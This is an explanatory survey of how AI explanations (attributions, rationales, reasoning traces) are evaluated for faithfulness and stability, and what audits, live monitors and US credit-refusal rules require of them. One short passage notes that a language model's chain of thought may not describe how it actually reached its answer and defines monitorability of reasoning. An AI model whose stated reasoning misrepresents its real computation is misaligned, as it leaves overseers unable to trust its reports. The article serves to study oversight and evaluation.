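# What Audits, Live Monitoring and Regulatory Reports Require of AI Explanations

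## Explanations, three uses and three properties

An explanation of an AI system's output is any account of why the system gave that output. People want explanations because the most capable machine-learning models are very hard to interpret directly. A deep neural network computes its output using millions of learned parameters, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. Explainable AI, the research field that addresses this problem, offers methods that reduce the computation to something a person can use, such as a list of scores, a heatmap over an image or a sentence of reasons.

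Explanations are also hard to evaluate. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or apply measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. One reason there are so many measures is that nobody has a known correct explanation to check against, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. This lack of a correct answer is a central complaint of Seth and Sankarapu (2025) in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*.

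Another cause is that people want explanations for different purposes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) compares a hospital deciding whether a cardiac-arrest warning system is ready for use with a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. The hospital can accept a long explanation of the whole model and will take the time to go through it. The applicant needs a short list of changes that would each affect the decision.

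### Forms of explanation

The most common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. Most attributions are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model gives its output. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of how partners in a joint venture should split the proceeds.

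To calculate Shapley values, one starts from a reference input, such as the profile of an approved applicant, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case at hand, and records how much the score changes each time. The size of a change can depend on which features have already been switched, so one repeats the process for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. For example, if two features add 4 points to a score only when both are present, the one switched second adds 4 points and the other adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 2. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference's score, and they depend on which reference is used.

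Selected reasons are a subset of the features, listed without weights. When the input is text, the subset consists of snippets, and researchers call it a rationale. Practitioners often get selected reasons from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have passed with 3,000 less in card debt.

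Language models introduced the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons, before its final answer or action. The model being examined writes this account itself, and the account may not be true. The text may drive the answer, or the model may compute the answer in a quite different way from the one the text describes.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network. They look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that recur and seem to stand for something, and describe in words what activates each one and how it affects the output. They need access to the model's activations and usually its weights, whereas anyone who can send inputs and read outputs can run LIME.

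### Who reads the explanation, and what follows

| Use | Reader | When | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An auditor testing a claim about the system | Before release or at intervals, with days or weeks to spend | Accept the claim, reject it or ask for more evidence |
| Live monitoring | A person or program watching the system run | During operation, often within seconds | Raise an alarm, block an action or let it pass |
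| Regulatory statement | A regulator, or the person whom a decision affects | After the decision, or on a filing date | Accept the stated reason, correct an error, contest or enforce |

These readers differ most in how they can check what they read. An auditor who doubts an explanation can query the model again, try a second method or demand deeper access. Auditors usually test general claims, such as that a lending model does not use ethnicity, and a single well-chosen counterexample can disprove one. The main risk for an auditor is that an explanation leaves something out, especially when the company supplying it has an interest in the result.

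In live monitoring, much of the information comes from how explanations change from day to day. An explanation that is wrong in the same way every day may still be useful, because a constant error cancels out when explanations are compared. Random variation is far more damaging, because any change it causes could trigger a false alarm.

A refused applicant gets one explanation and cannot run the model again, but can check the stated reason against the facts. If the reason is a missed payment, the applicant knows whether they missed one. They have to trust that the missed payment caused the refusal, unless a regulator with more access investigates.

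### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the system's output. Researchers measure it by turning the explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction on the model.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, do this for attributions. Write s(x) for the model's score on the input x, φ for the list of attributions and I for a perturbation, which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attributions predict that the score will fall by φ·I: multiply each attribution by the amount taken from its feature, then add up. The real fall is s(x) − s(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two,

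infidelity(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

where E stands for the average over whatever perturbations the evaluator has chosen. Lower is better, and 0 means that every prediction came out exactly right.

Suppose a model's score is 3a + 2b, and two explanations of it give a and b the attributions (3, 2) and (2, 3). An evaluator subtracts one unit from a alone, from b alone or from both, each with probability one third. The score falls by 3, 2 and 5, respectively. The attributions (3, 2) predict these falls, so their infidelity, the mean squared error of the predictions, is 0. The attributions (2, 3) predict falls of 2, 3 and 5, so their infidelity is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3.

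Both explanations sum to 5. The completeness axiom, a popular check, requires only that attributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and at some baseline. With a and b both at 1 and a baseline of zero, the attributions (2, 3) pass this check even though they rank the wrong feature first.

Completeness in the everyday sense, which is more important to an auditor, means that an explanation leaves out nothing that affected the output. An explanation that gives four of six reasons is incomplete even if all four are true. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction within faithfulness, between formulations that penalise false negatives (the explanation omits an important feature) and those that penalise false positives (it credits a feature that had no effect). A false positive does the most harm to their loan applicant, who would waste effort changing a feature that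 has no effect, but a false negative is the more serious mistake in an audit for discrimination.

Infidelity scores also depend heavily on the choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each reach the lowest possible infidelity for some choice. Gradients do so when the changes are vanishingly small, and Shapley values do so when the evaluator removes features in groups with a particular weighting. A developer who picks both the explanation method and the test can therefore pick a test on which that method is certain to get the best possible score. Seth and Sankarapu list adjusting evaluation parameters like this as a way to manipulate results. An auditor learns very little from an infidelity figure without knowing which perturbations produced it.

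Selected reasons carry no weights to multiply, so evaluators delete and keep pieces of the input instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed two such measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text. With R for the selected reasons and s for the probability of the class that the model predicted,

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

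A low sufficiency figure is good, although the name can be confusing, because it means the score stays high when only the reasons are kept. A high comprehensiveness figure is good because it means the score drops sharply when the reasons are removed.

An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Suppose a fraud model flags a payment with full confidence if either of two warning signs is present, and this payment shows both. An explanation that names one sign scores a perfect 0 on sufficiency. It also scores 0 on comprehensiveness, no better than naming nothing, because the other sign is enough for the model to flag the payment. Now suppose the model requires both signs. The same explanation scores 1 on both measures, which is the best score for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

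Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses one model with four features, each on or off. With all four on, the model's score is 20, and switching off a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. The two deletion measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, take the two features with the highest attribution scores as the selected reasons. The results for three competing attributions are as follows.

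| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly match the drops in score from switching off each feature alone, but keeping only features 1 and 2 lowers the score from 20 to 1, because feature 1 contributes little unless feature 3 or 4 is also on. The model is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

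Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is the wrong one. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them, that they would be enough to produce it, or that their weights predict what happens when they change, and the list itself doesn't show which is meant. The evaluator has to decide from the purpose of the explanation, and sometimes the setting helps, as the law on credit refusals does in the United States. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, consider some of these metrics too unreliable for real use. The argument from purpose seems better, but for audits the company has to commit to one of the three claims before it sees the scores. Otherwise it can run all three measures and then say that the one with the best score fits the explanation's purpose.

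All of these tests have limits. A sentence with half its words deleted may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may then fall because the input is unusual, regardless of how much the deleted words contributed to the original score. The formulas also assume a numerical score and an input that can be divided into features. A chain of thought does not fit these assumptions well, and for reasoning traces researchers often study a narrower property, monitorability, which is how well a given monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the model's reasoning, actions and answers.

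### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x

Here E(x) is the explanation at x, and the double bars stand for distance. A low L means a stable explanation. If changing one reading by 0.1 turns the attributions from (3, 2) into (2, 3), the attributions have changed by √2, or about 1.41, and the ratio is about 14. No value is good in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods. Yeh and colleagues record just the largest change in the explanation, without dividing by the change in the input, and this stays finite in cases where the ratio does not. Chen and colleagues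 note that a few outliers can determine either measure. The usual solution is to average over the neighbourhood.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their attributions varied widely between neighbouring points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also made an almost invisible change to a photograph that a classifier had labelled a bull mastiff. The label stayed the same and its probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heatmap changed drastically. They had searched for the worst change they could find, so such cases will be rarer in ordinary operation. But random noise alone considerably changed the explanations of a digit classifier.

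In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) examine whether explanations stay stable across similar inputs, model updates, shifts in the data and successive moments in time. They also require that duplicated information not affect an explanation, so recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change its apparent importance. For each kind of change, they average the distance Δ between the original explanation and the new ones and report 1/(1 + Δ), so a perfectly stable explanation scores 1. They find widespread failures among popular methods.

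For someone who has to act on an explanation, the kinds of instability mean quite different things. Repeated runs are the cleanest case. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same model and the same applicant can disagree, and if the model is fixed the disagreement is pure noise from the method. (A language model that samples its words is another story. Two runs are two computations, so two reasoning traces can differ and both be true.)

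It is less clear whether explanations should stay stable when a model is retrained. Sengupta and colleagues want them to stay stable if the update barely alters the model's predictions, but this is harder to justify when features are correlated, as income and house value are. Two models can agree on nearly every applicant while one relies on income and the other on house value. If an update has swapped one for the other, a faithful explanation should change, and an auditor would want to know. For stability over time, the reasonable requirement is that explanations drift no faster than the model and its inputs, because conditions change from one hour or month to the next.

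More stability is therefore not always better, because a faithful explanation of an erratic model must itself be erratic. Adding a third reading, c, to the earlier example shows this. The score is 3a + 2b while c is below some threshold and 2a + 3b once c passes it. Two cases with a and b both at 1, and with c just below the threshold in the first and just above it in the second, both score 5. Yet the faithful attributions for a and b are (3, 2) in the first case and (2, 3) in the second. These are √2 apart however close the cases are, so the stability ratio grows without bound as the gap closes. Reporting (2.5, 2.5) in both cases would be perfectly stable, but with the same three perturbations as before, that explanation has an infidelity of 1/6 on each side of the threshold, so it is wrong about both. The most stable explanation possible never varies at all and, as Yeh and colleagues point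 out, is empty.

An explanation can also be much more sensitive to small changes in the input than the model is, which is a fault in the explanation method. Yeh and colleagues show that when this happens, infidelity must be high for some nearby input. They address it by averaging the explanation over many small random shifts of the input, a technique known as SmoothGrad. For gradient explanations of a digit classifier, this reduced the largest change in the explanation from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Making an explanation more stable therefore need not make it less faithful, as long as the instability came from the method.

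*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) quantifies the limit of this remedy. For SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the stability ratio stays below the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the spread of the random shifts. The guarantee is therefore weaker for models with steeper gradients. An evaluator can strengthen it by widening the shifts, but if they are too wide, the explanation describes the surrounding cases more than the case in question.

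How stable an explanation should be depends on its reader. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model should see every influence, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data is better off with the influences that persist. An auditor looking for faults is in the debugger's position. A monitor mainly needs the noise between repeated runs to be small relative to the shift the alarm should detect. A refused applicant gets little help from a reason that would have been different if they had applied a day later. But if the model is that unstable, the regulator should know about it, and smoothing would hide the instability.

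### Alignment with the reader

An explanation's alignment is how well it fits its readers' domain knowledge, their way of reasoning or the legal category they must apply. This is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values. An attribution of 0.4 to "variable 212" may be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer, a cardiologist or a judge.

One can test alignment by asking readers, or by comparing the explanation with what people would have said. The data sets in *ERASER* allow this comparison because human annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. A large overlap between these snippets and a model's selected reasons shows that the reasons look like a person's, but not that the model used them. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility to humans do not necessarily go together, and they recommend testing the two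 separately.

A plausible explanation can be false because a method may highlight striking features of the input regardless of how the model uses them. One check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Yeh and colleagues replaced the final layer of a trained image classifier with random numbers and compared the heatmaps from before and after. When the maps showed the size of each score without its sign, the rank correlation between the two sets was between 0.57 and 0.62 for four common methods (with the signs kept, it was 0.18 or less). Much of a heatmap that traces a bird can remain when the network no longer recognises anything, so a viewer may be wrong to conclude from it that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

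Conversely, a faithful explanation can look wrong when the model uses unexpected evidence. In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues built pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. For one model, they randomly replaced the photographs so often that only the caption was reliable, and the model learned to use the caption and ignore the animal. A faithful heatmap for this model highlights the caption rather than the bird, so a person who expects the bird to matter would be tempted to think the heatmap is wrong.

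They then showed heatmaps to 16 people and asked which half of the picture the model relied on. People were right 88 percent of the time with the lowest-infidelity heatmaps, and between 47 and 53 percent of the time, about chance, with three gradient-based alternatives. The study was small, and the lowest-infidelity heatmaps were made by perturbing those same two halves, which gave them an advantage on this question. Still, it shows that people can read an odd-looking explanation correctly when it is faithful and clear.

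Outside such an experiment, the reader does not know which half the model used. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a surprising explanation may therefore come from a flawed model that the method describes correctly, or from a sound model that the method describes badly. A reassuring explanation is just as ambiguous, since the model and the method may both be sound or may both have failed. The researchers consider misplaced trust in a flawed model the more critical mistake. Readers are also least likely to catch this mistake, because they have little reason to investigate an explanation that looks right.

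## What experts and users say an audit needs

No explanation is equally good in every respect, so someone has to decide which properties matter most for a given use. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, an early attempt to find out, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected twelve criteria for good explanations from the research literature. They asked two groups to rate how important each criterion would be for particular tasks, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

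One group was 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each expert imagined one of five systems, which gave investment advice, assessed loan applications, screened job applicants, diagnosed illnesses or predicted reoffending. They rated the criteria for six uses: improving a model, assessing what a system can do, supporting a decision, adjusting a system, learning about a domain, and auditing. The other group was 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and imagined using the investment system. They rated the criteria for all of these uses except improving a model, because most had no experience of that. Few knew much about explainable AI, so Liao and colleagues first taught them the criteria using explanations of film recommendations, and dropped anyone who failed more than half of the exercises.

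The table shows the mean ratings for seven of the twelve criteria. The last column gives the experts' ratings for model improvement, for comparison.

| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Auditing, both groups | Auditing, experts | Auditing, end users | Model improvement, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Be true to how the system works | 4.66 | 4.54 | 4.78 | 4.61 |
| Openness about its limits | State, for example, when it holds | 4.36 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
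| Completeness | Cover everything the system uses, or apply to many outputs | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 3.67 |
| Uncertainty | Show how confident the system is | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4.12 | 4.24 |
| Stability | Stay consistent for similar cases | 3.97 | 3.83 | 4.12 | 4.27 |
| Comprehensibility | Be easy to understand | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| Coherence | Agree with what the reader knows of the domain | 3.27 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 3.18 |

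Experts and users both rated faithfulness highest for auditing. Its lead over openness about limits is of borderline significance in the combined ratings (p = 0.051), and the top three criteria do not differ significantly among experts alone.

Openness about limits received a high rating, but few explanation methods do anything to provide it. Auditors have good reason to want it. For example, they can't tell what a company's Shapley values mean without knowing which reference input the company used.

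The importance of completeness depends heavily on the use. The experts ranked it third for auditing but last of twelve criteria for decision support, with a rating of 3.11. A person deciding one case can manage with the main reasons, whereas omissions are an auditor's main risk. One expert, thinking of legal compliance checks, wanted explanations that were truthful and covered every component. However, the survey's definition of completeness combines two ideas, so the rating doesn't show whether the experts wanted explanations that leave nothing out or explanations that apply to many outputs.

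The experts' ratings placed stability sixth for auditing and second for model improvement. This is hard to reconcile with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's view that someone debugging a model should see even its unstable influences. Perhaps the experts reasoned that a developer needs a problem to recur in order to fix it, while an auditor needs only one counterexample. But Liao and colleagues did not directly test the difference between the two ratings, 3.83 and 4.27, and it may be noise. They also asked only about consistency across similar cases, not across repeated runs on the same case.

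### Agreement with what the auditor already knows

Coherence ranked ninth among the twelve criteria for auditing. The low rating makes sense because auditors look for problems nobody expected. If a hiring model marked down applicants from certain postcodes, an explanation method that favoured familiar reasons would hide the fault.

The survey supports this reading only weakly. Coherence ranked near the bottom for every use, not just auditing. Novelty, which means giving new or surprising information, ranked last for auditing at 2.73, though respondents with unexpected faults in mind would seem likely to value surprise. They may have thought that an auditor should not care whether an explanation is surprising. Liao and colleagues call the importance of both criteria unclear.

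Coherence is also only part of what alignment means here. None of the survey's twelve criteria covers whether an explanation fits a legal category, so the survey can't show how much such a fit matters to an auditor who has to apply a statute.

The ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. No participant audited anything, so the ratings cannot show that auditors find more faults when their explanations are more faithful. There were only about seven experts for each of the five systems, so the finding of no significant difference between types of system is weak evidence that the type doesn't matter. None of the experts gave auditing as their job, and the uses did not include live monitoring or reports to a regulator.

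### From ratings to prerequisites

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A practitioner would score an explanation method on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance for the intended use and add up the results. Liao and colleagues expect explanations by example to do well for decision support and badly for auditing, because these are easy to understand but not very stable or complete.

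Adding up scores lets an explanation's strengths offset its weaknesses. If each property is scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by its combined auditing rating, a perfectly faithful explanation gets 4.66 points for faithfulness. An entirely false one that is short and tailored to its reader gets 2.84 points for compactness and 2.87 for personalisation, for a total of 5.71, even though it is useless to an auditor.

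The alternative is to treat some properties as prerequisites for others. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026), a preprint by researchers in computer science and philosophy, proposes arranging the goals of explanation in a dependency graph. An arrow from one goal to another means that pursuing the second makes no sense until the first has been met. Trust and accountability, for example, rely on faithfulness and robustness. If faithfulness is a prerequisite, brevity can't compensate for a false explanation.

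The proposal responds to a common complaint. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) notes that it is often unclear how explanation methods are meant to serve the goals people set for them, such as finding discrimination or helping a person oversee a system. Experts draw a graph by starting from the final goals of a particular use and working backwards to what those goals require, revising until they agree. It helps to ask whether each goal constrains the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, a person or an institution. The experts then assess how feasible each goal is by checking whether it has a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm that can achieve it and a way to measure success. Wherever one of these is missing, they write a research task.

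### The graph for an audit

The preprint's example is a mandatory audit that a system must pass before it can go on the market. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent. Working backwards from these goals, the researchers use the EU's AI Act and other regulatory frameworks to identify what the law requires of the system itself, including resilience, by which they mean security and safety. They place all these system properties before the institutional goals.

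Three requirements on explanations come before the system properties. The auditor must be able to obtain the explanations, understand them and learn something about the system from them. The researchers set these requirements because the auditing body relies on explanations for the information it needs to judge the system.

On feasibility, they report that faithfulness, robustness of explanations (their term for stability) and bias detection all have formal definitions and measures. Most system properties also have established measures, but these don't involve explanations. Except for fairness, little research has explored how an explanation could show that a system has such properties, for example that it is robust or protects privacy.

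The goal is a structured audit report that gives the assumptions, limitations and evidence behind each claim. To produce one, regulators and researchers would have to settle the minimum that the law requires, and researchers would have to work out which explanation techniques are relevant to which system properties. Someone would also have to build ways to verify what explanations reveal about a system, and cognitive studies would have to establish what auditors can understand.

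However, the feasibility check seems to conflict with the graph. If auditors can measure a system's accuracy or robustness by running tests, they don't need explanations to judge those properties. The case for explanations is stronger when an audit tests a claim about reasons, such as the claim that a lender never turns anyone down because of their ethnicity.

### The graph for human oversight

In the other example, a company that deploys a system wants a person to reject malicious inputs and correct errors during operation. The final goals are responsibility and performance. The researchers, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, say responsibility requires the overseer to know enough about the situation, have self-control, be able to affect the outcome and have intentions that suit the role.

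From these conditions they derive what explanations must offer. The overseer must be able to understand them in context, act on them in time and stay in control. This requires an explanation method that is available and efficient while the system runs, helps the overseer follow the system's state, and gets the order of events right. They also reason that performance depends on security and safety, which depend on a robust AI system, which depends on robust explanations. The last step is doubtful, because a system can withstand attacks even if nobody explains its outputs.

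According to the feasibility check, usable tests exist for faithfulness and robustness, and anomaly detection can be used for monitoring. Getting the order of events right is harder because it requires explanations with a causal structure, which current methods largely lack. "Understandable", "effective" and "suited to the context" have no precise definitions yet. Techniques may also conflict. Most of these properties rely on feature attributions, but explanations that a person can act on are easier to build from concepts, such as the shape of a tumour, than from scores for individual pixels. The researchers therefore list making the techniques work together as a task, along with developing causal explanations, improving interfaces and running psychological studies of what makes an explanation effective.

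Resilience appears in both graphs but has a different role in each. An overseer uses explanations to keep the system safe, while an auditor uses them to find out whether it is safe. Unlike an auditor, an overseer has to intervene, and therefore needs speed and a correct order of events.

The oversight example does specify what information the overseer needs. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for applications built on language models, reports that writers on oversight often invoke a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. It also finds few studies that test whether oversight stops harmful outputs.

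The dependency graphs also lack this kind of evidence. The researchers present them as their own interpretation, accept that other experts could draw them differently, and report no large-scale empirical validation. Treating faithfulness as a prerequisite still seems right for an audit, but the argument for it is conceptual, and many of the graphs' other arrows are open to dispute.

### Why an audit may need stability after all

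*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a spring 2025 meeting where twenty researchers discussed how to evaluate explanations. They met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The participants started from the survey's twelve criteria and found them too technical. They thought the criteria left out, among other things, trust, reliance, the user's mental load and situational awareness, which includes anticipating what a system will do next.

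For auditing, they recommend measuring whether the auditor actually understands the system, whether explanations are faithful and stable, how many cases the explanations cover, and how much the auditor reports trusting the system. They consider reliance and joint human-AI performance irrelevant, presumably because an auditor judges the system rather than working with it.

Their list thus puts stability alongside faithfulness, whereas the survey's experts ranked it only sixth. A case study on hiring, also in the report, shows why. An auditor who uses feature scores to draw conclusions about the whole classifier has to generalise from the candidates examined. This works only if similar candidates get similar explanations and the auditor examines enough candidates.

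How much stability an audit needs therefore depends on what the auditor wants to show. One faithful explanation of one decision can be enough to refute the claim that a hiring model ignores gender. To support the claim, the auditor needs faithful, stable explanations that cover many kinds of candidate. Explanations of the whole model would avoid the need to generalise from single decisions, and the participants consider them the most helpful kind for auditing. They see explanations of single decisions as a way to notice that something is wrong.

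The seminar treats auditing and assessing a system's capabilities as the same use, which is questionable because the survey's ratings for the two differ a great deal. In the combined ratings, comprehensibility tied for first for capability assessment but ranked seventh for auditing, while completeness ranked eleventh for capability assessment but third for auditing. A prospective user who wants a quick idea of what a system can do needs a different explanation from an auditor who must not miss anything.

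Self-reported trust is the other questionable choice, because an auditor's trust is not evidence that a system is fair. Actual understanding is a better measure because one can check it. Participants in a case study on intensive care suggest showing people new cases with explanations and asking them to predict the system's output. Comparing their accuracy with how well they think they understand the system would also reveal overconfidence.

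Auditors cannot answer some questions with current explanations. The security of a system depends partly on where its training data came from, which an explanation of its outputs does not reveal. In lending, nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so there is no full record for checking whether the refusals were fair. Fairness also depends on whether people received adequate information about a decision, which auditors cannot learn from the model. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that auditing requires explanations that the field does not yet provide.

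Their hiring study has been designed but not run, and it would not settle which explanations help an auditor. Participants, some of them playing job applicants, would look at different displays and fill in a questionnaire about how fair the system seems and how much they trust it. The answers could show which display makes a system look fair. To learn which display helps people catch an unfair system, the researchers would have to include a classifier with a known bias and count how many participants find it.

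## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long before lenders used machine learning. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The duty covers refusals of credit, refusals to raise a credit limit and certain unfavourable changes to an existing account, all of which the law calls adverse action. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. The adverse action notice must give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them.

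Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit in order to educate applicants and deter discrimination. The legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lists short residence in the area, a recent change of job and over-extended finances as reasons that applicants would benefit from knowing. Shanklin and colleagues cite a Senate report which argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions. A false reason defeats both purposes, because it leads the applicant to fix the wrong problem and lets a lender that refused someone because of their race conceal it.

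### Rules for the stated reasons

Regulation B, as quoted in the online discussion *reg b adverse action*, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

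The law therefore requires lenders to give the principal reasons faithfully, but lets them omit minor factors. The CFPB sets no maximum number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't define "principal", so if six factors had similar weight in a model's decision, the lender has to either list all six or leave some out.

When faithfulness conflicts with alignment, faithfulness comes first. A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

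The reasons must also come from the part of the decision that led to the refusal. If an application passes the scoring model and an employee then turns it down, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls into a grey band and the employee's review leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still misstate why the application was refused. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score, but a lender can't simply give those factors as its reasons for refusal.

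Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select reasons, and the CFPB gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results.

The two examples can give different results, and the regulation allows either. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for payment history and 15 for utilisation, the share of available credit in use. People who just passed average 60 and 45, so the applicant is 40 points short on payment history and 30 short on utilisation, and payment history is the leading reason. If all applicants average 42 and 41, the shortfalls are 22 and 26, and utilisation is the leading reason.

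Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. In a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, the effect of high utilisation may depend on how long the applicant has had credit, and there are no separate points to compare.

### Present law on complex models

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using such models must give applicants accurate reasons, however complex the algorithms are. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bureau withdrew the circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. A final rule published in April 2026 then removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately excluded a protected group, regardless of the lender's intent.

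The 2026 rule kept the notice duty and the ban on disparate treatment, which is treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. The accuracy requirement is also unaffected, because it rests on the regulation and its official interpretation, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

Removing the effects test makes less difference to notices than one might expect, because a notice that truthfully gives "length of residence" as a reason doesn't show whether this factor excludes one group more than another. Notices were always better suited to deterring deliberate discrimination, which is still illegal.

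### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to select reasons when factors interact. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. They demonstrate the procedure on a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, each described by ten features. The network predicts the probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above 0.25.

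The lender first groups features that measure much the same thing. In the demonstration, the ten features become five groups: balances, age of credit history, utilisation, past-due accounts and credit inquiries. (An inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit record, usually because that person has applied for credit.) Grouping gives reasons that an applicant can recognise. It also avoids testing the model on applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no accounts 30 days past due but two accounts 60 days past due.

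The lender then chooses an approved reference applicant. Nair and colleagues build this applicant from the 75th percentile of every feature, with the age of credit history reversed so that higher values mean higher risk. The reference applicant has a default probability of only 0.016.

Next, the lender calculates each group's Shapley value relative to this reference. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. With five groups, it uses the model's output for all 32 combinations of the reference's and the applicant's values, so it involves no random sampling. The groups with the largest values become the reasons.

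The table shows the contributions for two refused applicants, with shares of the total in brackets.

| Group of features | Applicant with default probability 0.294 | Applicant with default probability 0.858 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
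| Utilisation | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The reasons for the applicant in the middle column are a short credit history and several inquiries. For the other applicant, they are past-due accounts and a short history. Without grouping, the other applicant's two largest contributions would be the number of accounts 30 days past due (1.850) and the amount past due (1.712), so a notice with two reasons would list past-due debt twice and leave out the short history.

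### Which reference the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to show how the setting of an explanation can justify a measure of its faithfulness. They first turn the procedure into such a measure, which involves switching various sets of the refused applicant's factors to the reference's values. For each set, they record how far the score falls and what share of the factors named in the notice the set contains. The more strongly these two quantities are correlated, the better the notice does. With a suitable weighting of the sets, the notice with the highest correlation is always the one that the Wells Fargo procedure selects.

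Anyone who defends the procedure's choice of reasons must therefore defend the parts of this measure, including its reference and its treatment of joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues look for support in what the notice explains, in the rules on its content and in its purposes.

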